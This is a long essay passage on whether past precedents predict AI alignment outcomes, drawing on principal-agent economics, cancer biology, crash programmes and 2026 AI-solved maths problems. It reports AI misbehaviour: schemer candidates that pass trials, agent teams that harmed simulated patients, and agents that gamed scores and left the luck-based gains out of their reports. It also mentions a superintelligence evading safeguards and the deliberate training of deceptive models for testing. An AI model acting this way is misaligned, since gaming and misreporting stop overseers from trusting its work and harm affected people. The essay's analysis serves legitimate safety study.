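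In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined whether the economic research supports Hanson. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal is worse at reasoning than the agent. Most models also assume that courts will enforce any contract, which may not hold for an AI too powerful to punish.

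These models are also limited because the principal nearly always knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett gave the example of someone who rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, thinking only of ways to store it underground. If the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also work but would kill everyone, the agent would be rewarded for using it. Garrett said that economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions. Their rarity in the literature is therefore not evidence that they can't happen.

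Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't need unusually large losses from delegation. AI systems could earn ordinary rewards for ordinary work, grow rich and influential together, and later come into conflict with people. Economists can use models to estimate how much an agent earns, but not what it will do with the money. In Carlier and Davidson's example, an employee who saves up her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer doesn't count as an agency cost.

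Hanson answered that people could call any theory brittle or limited. Real employers often fail to foresee what their employees might do, so if this mattered much, economists would have had good reason to study it. He had claimed only that anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to argue for it. That is fair, and Carlier and Davidson don't show that smarter agents are worse. But they do weaken the precedent set by firms. Employees' unforeseen acts have mostly done limited harm because one employee can't do very much, and people expect superintelligence to remove that limit.

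Carlier and Davidson suggest that kings and their guards might be a closer comparison. Armies are a modern version, since soldiers could overpower the government that employs them. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 attempted coups since 1950, about half of them successful. Many other countries have had strong armies for generations without a coup attempt, so an agent that could take over won't necessarily do so. But soldiers who plan a coup need other soldiers to join them and civilians to obey afterwards, while an AI that could copy itself might not need either.

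### The heir and the job candidates

Cotra proposed a harder version of Hanson's example in 2021. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire someone to run the company and serve as guardian, with no résumés or references to go on. Some candidates are saints, who want to help. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child now, regardless of the consequences. Others are schemers, who want the job for their own purposes.

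The child could ask candidates to explain their plans, but couldn't tell a good plan from one that merely sounds good. The child could hire the person whose decisions most resemble the child's own, but a company run on an eight-year-old's judgment would soon fail. A trial period would show who makes the child happiest or puts the most money in the bank, but both a sycophant and a patient schemer could do well in it.

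Hanson's analogy of a young monarch and Cotra's analogy of a child heir lead to different conclusions mainly because the monarch and the heir have different people and institutions around them. A real heir would have courts, banks, relatives and rival advisers, most of them as capable as the candidates. Developers of superintelligence would have no comparably capable outsiders to help them, but they could copy a candidate, test it thousands of times and examine its internals. Cold Takes suggests that the child could also get the candidates to criticise each other, and would then only need to check basic facts. This fails if most candidates are schemers who gain more by cooperating with each other. Cotra's story gives no basis for estimating how many are schemers, because she doesn't explain how the candidates came to have the motives they do. For AI, the proportion of schemers depends on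 what training produces.

### Teams of AI agents

A firm can also go wrong when all its employees mean well. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to single AI agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team were copies of one Claude model, and none had a hidden goal.

One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and discharging the rest at $500 each brought the average to at least $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and teams tended to choose cost. With Mythos Preview,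 the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after its own part, so teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data. When an agent noticed that patients would be harmed, it was less likely to fix the problem and more likely to leave it to someone else. The gap averaged 24 points across all five models, but only 4 among runs that were alike in whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

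Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. Teams did about as well as single agents when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with the power to change anyone's code. Many companies have learned to appoint a safety officer for similar reasons.

The results are mixed on whether more capable agents are harder to manage. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap there. But the study shows that testing one agent isn't enough to predict how a company staffed by its copies will behave.

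### A body from a single cell

Cells in an animal almost never work against it, though each has most of the machinery it would need to multiply on its own. This is partly because of how a body begins. According to the classical theories that Caltech describes, multicellular life began either when cells stayed attached after dividing or when separate cells gathered into groups.

Some slime moulds still use the second method. When food runs out, thousands of amoebae crawl together. About a fifth of them form a stalk and die, and the rest become spores on top of it, which can spread to new places. If the amoebae come from different families, a strain that contributes few cells to the stalk gets more than its share of spores. Biologists call such strains cheaters. Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* describes computer models in which cheaters win in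 the same way, unless something like close kinship or a social norm restrains them.

An animal starts as one fertilised egg, so its cells are nearly clones. A skin cell that dies for the good of the body loses nothing in evolutionary terms, because the eggs or sperm carry the same genes. Mammals also set aside the germ line, the cells that will become eggs and sperm, early in embryonic development. A mutation that makes a skin cell multiply may help that cell's descendants for a few years, but they die with the animal. Over many generations, natural selection therefore favours genes that make whole bodies work.

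A few cancers spread between animals. Tasmanian devils spread a facial cancer by biting each other, and dogs pass on a tumour during mating. The dog tumour began in a single animal thousands of years ago. Cells that can move to a new body outlive the old one, so selection favours them even though they harm every animal they enter.

### Stopping the cells that break away

DNA gets damaged throughout life, so a shared start isn't enough. Bodies have several further defences:

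1. Programmed cell death. A cell that is badly damaged or no longer needed takes itself apart. Many cells also need constant chemical signals from their neighbours to stay alive, so one that drifts out of place usually dies.
2. The protein p53, made from a gene called TP53. It builds up when DNA is damaged, stops the cell from dividing, and can trigger its death if the damage is too serious. About half of human cancers have a mutation in this gene. Most people who inherit one faulty copy get cancer.
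3. Tissue structure. In the gut, long-lived stem cells sit at the bottom of tiny pits. Their offspring move upwards and fall off within about a week, taking most new mutations with them.
4. Immune surveillance. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and immune cells kill those that show abnormal ones. Transplant patients, who take drugs that suppress the immune system, get cancer about twice as often as other people.

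For a single cell, this works astonishingly well. A body replaces roughly 330 billion cells a day, which comes to about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in 80 years. About 40% of Americans are diagnosed with cancer at some point. If every division carried the same small risk p, then

1 − (1 − p)^(10¹⁶) = 0.4,

which makes p about one in 20 million billion. Yet the risk for the whole person is 40%, because there are so many divisions and one runaway cell can be enough. Worldwide, where people have less access to diagnosis and more often die young of something else, about one person in five develops cancer. About one man in nine and one woman in twelve die of it.

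Cancer also shows how layered defences wear out. In 1954 Peter Armitage and Richard Doll noticed that death rates from several cancers rose with about the sixth power of age, so a 70-year-old's risk was about 2⁶, or 64, times a 35-year-old's. Death rates would rise this way if a cell needed about seven separate changes to become deadly. But the changes aren't independent. A cell with one change may multiply faster and leave thousands of descendants, any of which could acquire the next. A cell that loses p53 also tolerates damage that would otherwise kill it. Bowman's checks for misaligned models could fail together in a similar way.

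### Elephants and mice

A larger body has more cells that could go wrong. If a person's lifetime risk of cancer is 40%, an animal with k times as many cells, the same lifespan and the same risk per cell has a risk of

1 − 0.6ᵏ.

With ten times as many cells, the risk is 99.4%. An elephant has about 70 times as many cells as a person, so nearly every elephant should get cancer. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that people have about a thousand times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but aren't obviously more prone to cancer. Biologists call this Peto's paradox.

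Elephants seem to have evolved extra protection against cancer. In 2015 Joshua Schiffman and colleagues reported that elephants have 20 copies of TP53, while people have one from each parent, and estimated that only about 5% of elephants die of cancer. Damaged elephant cells also self-destructed more readily than damaged human cells. Most of the extra copies are incomplete, though, and biologists are still working out which of them do anything. Whales don't have these extra copies and must rely on other defences. Bowhead whales, for example, appear to be unusually good at repairing DNA.

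Recent studies disagree about how general the paradox is. In 2022 Orsolya Vincze and colleagues examined records for 110,148 zoo mammals of 191 species and found that the risk of dying of cancer was almost unrelated to a species' size or lifespan. In 2025 George Butler and colleagues studied 263 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians and found more cancer in the larger ones. Butler's team counted tumours found after death, whether or not they had killed the animal, so the two studies didn't measure quite the same thing. The team also found that mammals and birds whose ancestors had grown large unusually quickly had less cancer than expected for their size.

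In both studies, large animals got far less cancer than you would expect from their number of cells. Cancer defences that are good enough for a mouse would fail in an elephant, so evolution must have strengthened them as bodies grew. This is encouraging for people who expect AI safeguards to improve along with AI, but bodies grew over millions of years, and the animals whose defences fell behind died.

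### Evolution as a precedent for AI

The best-known argument from evolution is about species, not cells. Yudkowsky and Soares often point out that natural selection "trained" humans to spread their genes, and humans then invented contraception. Jacob Cannell replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that evolution succeeded by the only measure that matters. There are more than 10,000 times as many humans as one would expect for a typical great ape species. Cannell argues that if intelligence usually turned a species against spreading its genes, archaeologists should have found the ruins of clever species that stopped reproducing.

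Several readers objected to the measure. One described a gene that helps its carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours but makes everyone in the species have slightly fewer. Such a gene spreads to the whole population even if it drives the species to extinction, so evolution favours genes that become more common relative to others, not large populations. People who turn down the chance to donate sperm or eggs aren't trying to make their genes relatively more common. Cannell answered that humans aren't a failure so far by any sensible measure.

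The lack of ruins is weak evidence, because intelligent species may be rare. As far as anyone knows, only one species has ever developed advanced technology. One success would prove little in any case, and this one proves even less because people would not be around to discuss a failure. Cannell acknowledges this selection effect.

Softmax's *scaling alignment* takes cells as its model. Softmax, a start-up whose founders include Emmett Shear, studies what it calls organic alignment, in which individuals learn to share the goal of a group's flourishing. A liver cell and a muscle cell, for example, do different jobs but keep the same body alive. Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. It argues that obedience works worst with very capable AI, because the person giving the orders is more likely to know less than the AI does. The company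 wants to train small groups of simple agents to cooperate, then combine them into larger groups, and eventually include people.

Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail and compares its failures to cancer. Critics doubt that AI agents trained this way would care about the group for its own sake, rather than cooperate only while it benefited them. They also point out that evolution can't design anything from the top down, so its reliance on cooperation among cells doesn't show that cooperation is better than control. Biologists don't fully understand how conflicts among cells came under control. The National Research Council's *Collective Behavior* (2015) includes this among the questions for a meeting of specialists from different fields.

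### Clones, but not ours

Copies of an AI model are even closer to being clones than the cells of a body are. This should make them good at cooperating, and about 1,200 OpenAI agents did cooperate in July 2026. But cells serve the body because they share its genes, and people share nothing of the kind with a model. Cells cloned from another animal can harm a body, as the tumours that dogs catch from each other do. If near-identical copies of a model have a goal that people don't share, their ability to cooperate makes them more dangerous.

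Cells are also much simpler than the body that controls them. Tumour cells mutate at random, and those the immune system fails to recognise survive. Even this unplanned process kills about ten million people a year. A superintelligence could study its safeguards and work out in advance how to get round them.

Animals have had more than 500 million years to evolve defences against cancer. Each cancer killed only its host, so the species survived and could evolve better defences, though selection did little about cancers that struck after the host had finished raising young. A population cannot evolve a defence against a failure that kills all of it. The evolution of these defences is much closer to how boilers became safe than to a first critical try.

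AI developers may still be able to use the germ line as a model. A body is safer because a faulty skin cell cannot influence the next generation. Leike's plan gives AI models that influence, since each model would help align its successor, and a misaligned one could pass on its faults or goals. Developers could prevent this by letting only people choose the training data and methods, but they would then lose much of the help that the plan depends on.

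## Whether breakthroughs can be had by a deadline

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to build the body's defences against cancer. AI developers have far less time to learn how to align a superintelligence. They need to know how before anyone builds one, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that superintelligence could arrive this decade. Researchers who think alignment lacks basic ideas doubt that anyone can produce them on schedule. Two kinds of record help to test that doubt: the history of crash programmes, which are large, well-funded efforts to solve a technical problem by a deadline, and how long famous mathematical problems have stayed unsolved.

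### Crash programmes that worked

People who want a big push on alignment often mention Apollo or the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is a more recent success. The Manhattan and Apollo costs below come from Stine (2009), *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, written for the US Congress.

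| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first success | 1942–1945 | 1961–1969 | May–December 2020 |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | About $15 billion |
| People at the peak | About 125,000 | About 400,000 | Mostly drug companies' own staff |
| Known at the start | Nuclear fission, discovered in 1938 | How to put a person in orbit | The virus's genetic code, and which of its proteins to target |

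The blog post *Could a new “Manhattan Project” produce radically new energy sources?* (Fabius Maximus, 2010) argues that the science behind the bomb and the Moon landing was already well developed. That is only partly true of the bomb. Fermi's reactor had not yet run when the Army took over the project in 1942. Then in 1944 physicists found that plutonium from reactors gives off too many stray neutrons for the planned design. A bomb of that type would have blown itself apart before much of the fuel could react. The Los Alamos laboratory switched to a harder design that used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and tested a working bomb within a year. So people can invent things under a deadline, at least when they know from theory exactly what the invention has to do.

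Money helped largely by paying for several bets at once. The Manhattan Project built plants for both uranium and plutonium because nobody knew which fuel would be ready in time. Warp Speed paid companies to start manufacturing vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked. Neither programme went to plan. Stine reports that the Manhattan Project cost fifteen times its original estimate of about $148 million. Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month.

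### Crash programmes that fell short

Other big efforts missed their targets by decades.

| Programme | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| War on Cancer (US, 1971) | Campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976 | The death rate, adjusted for age, rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third |
| Fifth Generation computers (Japan, 1982) | Machines that reason and understand language, within ten years | Working prototypes, at a cost of about $400 million, that industry largely ignored |
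| Fusion power | In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control fusion within two decades | In 2022 an experiment first released more energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel, but there is still no commercial power station |
| HIV vaccine (US, 1984) | A vaccine ready for testing in about two years | The most successful large trial, in 2009, cut infections by 31%, and no vaccine is on the market |

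These programmes had clear tests of success, as did the ones that worked. Everyone agrees that a vaccine should prevent infections and that a power station should produce more energy than it uses. Their researchers lacked knowledge of a central mechanism. Most people who catch Covid-19 recover, so vaccine designers knew that an immune system could defeat the virus. Almost nobody clears HIV without help, and the virus mutates so quickly that researchers still don't know how to produce lasting protection. Fusion researchers understood why nuclei fuse, but they underestimated how hard it would be to keep an extremely hot gas from losing its heat.

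Lack of money is a better excuse for missing deadlines in fusion than in cancer research. A 1980 American law called for a demonstration fusion plant by about 2000, but Congress never provided the funding to match.

A clear goal still matters, as Stine's third case shows. After the oil shock of 1973, the United States spent $118 billion on energy research over 35 years, more than it spent on Apollo. Between 1975 and 1980 it spent about $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's average. But the energy programme was supposed to make supplies more varied, commercially competitive and cleaner, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Apollo had to land people on the Moon and bring them back, and its only customer was the government, so the result didn't have to be cheap.

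The successes therefore had both a fairly settled theory and a clear test. These didn't guarantee success, since the Soviet Union had the same physics as NASA and its Moon rocket failed on all four launches. The sample is also biased, because people remember the programmes that worked, such as the bomb and the Moon landing, and most failed programmes never become famous. Hindsight also affects which theories look settled. In 1969 a full-page newspaper advertisement told President Nixon that a cure for cancer was close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into the Moon landing. Without hindsight, a government deciding whether to fund a crash programme has to rely on judgements like that one.

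Alignment is a poor candidate by these standards. It has no settled theory of what goals a trained model has, and no agreed test for a solution. OpenAI said in 2023 that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced machine learning and safety researchers. That requirement is sensible, but it tests whether experts are convinced, and experts were wrongly confident about curing cancer.

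### OpenAI's four-year plan

The closest thing alignment has had to a crash programme was probably Superalignment, a team OpenAI created in July 2023 to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July.

Leike gave a timetable in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He wanted the team to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, so that the vast majority of the remaining work would be engineering. He wanted that researcher to be mostly finished by mid-2026, leaving a year to align superintelligence with its help. The timetable therefore allowed about two years for whatever new ideas the plan needed. He said the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal.

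The team lasted ten months. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the team's work who said that it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One source said the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 people, and moved the remaining members to other jobs.

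The collapse of Superalignment shows a practical problem with running a crash programme inside a company. The team had to compete for chips with products that earned money, whereas the American government wanted a bomb and a Moon landing for their own sake. When Leike left, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Nobody can tell from the collapse whether a properly supplied team would have met the deadline.

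Publicly announced funding since then has been small by comparison. In 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research, and the UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund called the Alignment Project. AI companies also fund their own alignment research. But the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4% of American GDP in their peak years, which today would be more than $100 billion a year. Nobody knows how much funding on that scale would achieve for alignment, because nobody has tried anything like it.

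### How long conjectures last

Mathematics offers a larger sample than crash programmes do. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved, and the date someone proposed it is usually on record. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 which were still open.

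Averaging the time to solution would make conjectures look easier than they are, because the average would leave out the ones that nobody has solved. AI Impacts used a method that counts an open problem as having survived at least until the date of the survey. The share still unsolved after a given time closely followed an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about a century. If the half-life is h years, the chance of a solution within t years is

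1 − 2^(−t/h).

If a problem has a half-life of 100 years, its chance of being solved within ten years is 1 − 2^(−0.1), or about 7%. For OpenAI's four-year goal, the chance would be less than 3%. On an exponential curve, a problem's age makes no difference, so a conjecture that has stood for 150 years has the same 7% chance of being solved in the next decade as a new one.

Bergal warns that the sample is biased. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the half-life look too short. They may also remember a conjecture because it was unusually hard, which would make the half-life look too long.

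The estimate was close for one famous list. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems. At a half-life of a century, about 1.2 of them should have been solved by the summer of 2026, and mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Then AI systems settled two more within three months. If the half-life were still a century, the chance of two or more of the remaining six being settled in any given three months would be about 1 in 22,000.

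### The problems that fell in 2026

The base rate came from a time when only people worked on these problems. Over the course of 2026, that stopped being true.

| Problem | Proposed | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart | 1946 | An OpenAI model disproved it in May |
| Jacobian conjecture, on when formulas built from polynomials can be reversed | 1939 | By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable had refuted it in three or more dimensions |
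| Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations for fluids can break down | 2000, as a prize problem | OpenAI's agents settled it in September |
| Local smoothing conjecture, on how sharply waves can focus | 1991 | OpenAI's models proved it in October |
| Riemann hypothesis, on how prime numbers are distributed | 1859 | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November |

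The Navier–Stokes result looks the most like a crash programme. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but didn't contribute as experts in the subject. This is evidence against the view that some insights take decades however many researchers look for them.

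Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but says it caused controversy. The agents showed that a fluid's motion can "blow up", meaning that the equations stop giving a sensible answer, if an outside force pushes on the fluid in a particular way. 陳's *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (2026) reports that critics objected that a specially designed force exploited a loophole in how the problem was written. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a proof for fluids with no such force, but by the end of the month they had not released a key computer calculation.

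*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects reports that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude to the proof, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that on two occasions GPT-5.6 Pro solved, at its first attempt, a problem on which the mathematician Timothy Gowers had already spent considerable time.

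Four of the prize problems are still at least partly unsolved. One is P versus NP, so its mark on Olah's chart still represents an unsolved problem. In October OpenAI published a refutation of a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, but this doesn't settle P versus NP. For the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, OpenAI has published only partial results. The last problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force that holds quarks together inside a proton. OpenAI has proved that the theory exists in the required mathematical sense, but not that it has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for its particles.

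### A proof that nobody understands yet

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. He said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after checking four things:

1. The formal statement in Lean really says what the Riemann hypothesis says. Experts had already examined it carefully, as part of Lean's shared library of mathematics.
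2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it, so a bug in one of them couldn't have let an error through.

Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein has also begun a guide for human readers, with help from three companies' AI models. Its second version is 265 pages and reduces the proof to thirteen statements, none of which the guide itself fully proves. The Clay Mathematics Institute expects the road to human understanding to be "arduous" (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026).

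So mathematicians could be certain of the answer within a day, years before they are likely to understand it. On the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person and not in Lean. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Even if they had found none, nobody could have been sure it was right.

Alignment researchers can't check a solution this way, because they have no specification to check it against, and that affects how much AI can help. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong but convincing. Ten thousand agents make one attempt each. The chance that at least one is right is

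1 − 0.999^(10,000),

which is more than 99.99%. A proof checker throws out every convincing mistake, so only correct answers remain. Human reviewers without a checker would approve about 110 attempts, and about 100 of those would be wrong. Running more agents would produce more right answers but wouldn't improve that ratio.

The Jacobian counterexample is an extreme case of an answer that is easy to check. The mathematician Terence Tao observed that people can verify it extremely quickly but would have been very unlikely to find it by brute force.

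In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect the ratio to get worse. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts can reasonably disagree about what counts as success. Judging whether a result on today's models applies to a stronger one is a fuzzy task. If developers train agents to produce research that human reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI systems also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. For example, one might give a file a name that reveals the purpose of a test to the model being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do.

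Other sciences have had fuzzy judgements too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected this mistake, which did the physicists no harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers would get the same chance to correct a mistake safely.

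### How AI does at open-ended research

Leike's timetable called for an automated alignment researcher to be mostly ready by mid-2026. In August of that year, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a partial version. AI agents were given ten known faults to fix in small language models, including deception and flattery, and their results were scored on public tests. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and built on each other's results for up to two days. Their best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement held on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

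For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers had suggested one. The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by luck. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Developers can apparently buy quick progress on the parts of alignment that have a good test.

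Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what a good answer would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question, from a project at the AI Security Institute, was how to control the characters that a language model plays. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

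The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But their judgement was poor, and they dropped reasonable initial hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their token budget unused, so more resources alone would probably not have helped.

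A clear score isn't always enough to produce a breakthrough either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and could measure its own progress. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, then played this down or left it out in their written reports.

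These are small studies, and newer models have already replaced the ones they tested. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Few mathematicians would have predicted a year in advance that AI would settle two prize problems, so it would be unsafe to assume that agents will stay this bad at choosing what to study.

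### Judging research and producing it

Leike argues that people can do without a checker as good as Lean because research is easier to judge than to produce. He told Filan that judging alignment research still isn't easy, but AI assistants could help by writing critiques. For instance, a programmer who has missed a bug can usually confirm it once an assistant points it out.

Kirgis and colleagues found some support for this. Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The reviewer noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. It also listed serious and trivial faults together, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have rethought the work. A more lenient outside AI reviewer recommended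 accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight.

Human experts aren't very consistent judges either. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Because the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, a committee choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of those papers. The reviewers were therefore better than chance but far from reliable, even though they were judging ordinary research by people who mostly weren't trying to fool them.

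Leike proposed a way to measure how well reviewers with an AI assistant do when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a copy of a piece of work and see whether the assisted reviewer can find it. They also train a version of the assistant to tell the flawed copy from the original. If that version usually succeeds but the assistant seldom mentions the flaw in its critiques, the assistant can detect problems it isn't reporting, and reviewers shouldn't trust it.

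Filan worried that if people reward critiques that sound good, they might train an assistant that is excellent at sounding good, and then use it to train the next one. Leike agreed that whether this would happen was one of the main things to find out, and wanted to test it by deliberately training deceptive models and seeing whether the reviewers caught them. Leike also described an early experiment in which people who couldn't program used an AI assistant to look for problems in code, but didn't know enough to ask it the right questions.

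## Which machine learning problems went away with scale

The history of machine learning may be the nearest reference class for alignment, since alignment methods will probably have to work on the same kind of trained networks. Several problems that once seemed to need new ideas disappeared with scale (more parameters, training data and computing power), but others have remained after every increase so far.

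In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the AI researcher Rich Sutton describes how methods that use more computing have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Most chess researchers tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that building in human knowledge helps at first but later holds a field back, while search and learning keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

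All these examples have a clear test of success, such as who won the game or whether the machine recognised the word. They give us little evidence about problems where nobody can tell whether the machine succeeded.

### Pronouns and common sense

The word "it" refers to the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", but to the suitcase if "large" becomes "small". Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, called Winograd schemas, in 2010. A shortcut such as choosing the nearest noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so a program seemed to need common sense to score above 50%.

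Most of the scores below come from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) and is for a slightly larger set of sentences.

| Date | Best result |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Little better than chance |
| 2018 | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | 90.1% |

The successful programs were language models trained first on large amounts of text and then on sentences like those in the test. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of the test's creators that clever engineers would beat it without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the creators, concede that he was right.

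Broader common sense has also improved with scale. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of models twelve tests of ability, including four on everyday reasoning and others on mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. A single overall score accounted for about 70% of the differences between the models' results. Models trained only to predict text ranked in almost the same order by this score as by the computing power used to train them.

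### Understanding what people mean

Early writing on alignment often describes machines that take instructions too literally. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a building, and a genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the enchanted broom that floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

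Matthew Barnett, later a co-founder of Mechanize, argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 had largely overcome this problem by 2023, because it usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett thinks researchers at MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify human values about as well as an ordinary person could judge them and to get an AI to care about them. He takes GPT-4 as evidence that specifying them would be easier than the researchers had said.

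Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and had always thought the hard part was shaping its goals. He thought the complexity of human values matters because it makes them harder to instil in an AI. Barnett answered that the post was about having a usable statement of human values, and did not claim that MIRI thought a superintelligence wouldn't understand people.

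They are partly arguing about timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". His colleague Rob Bensinger has acknowledged that neither of them expected AI to handle language so well so early. AI came to understand language years before superintelligence, so researchers can use that ability to prepare for it. This is a reason to think alignment is easier than MIRI once expected.

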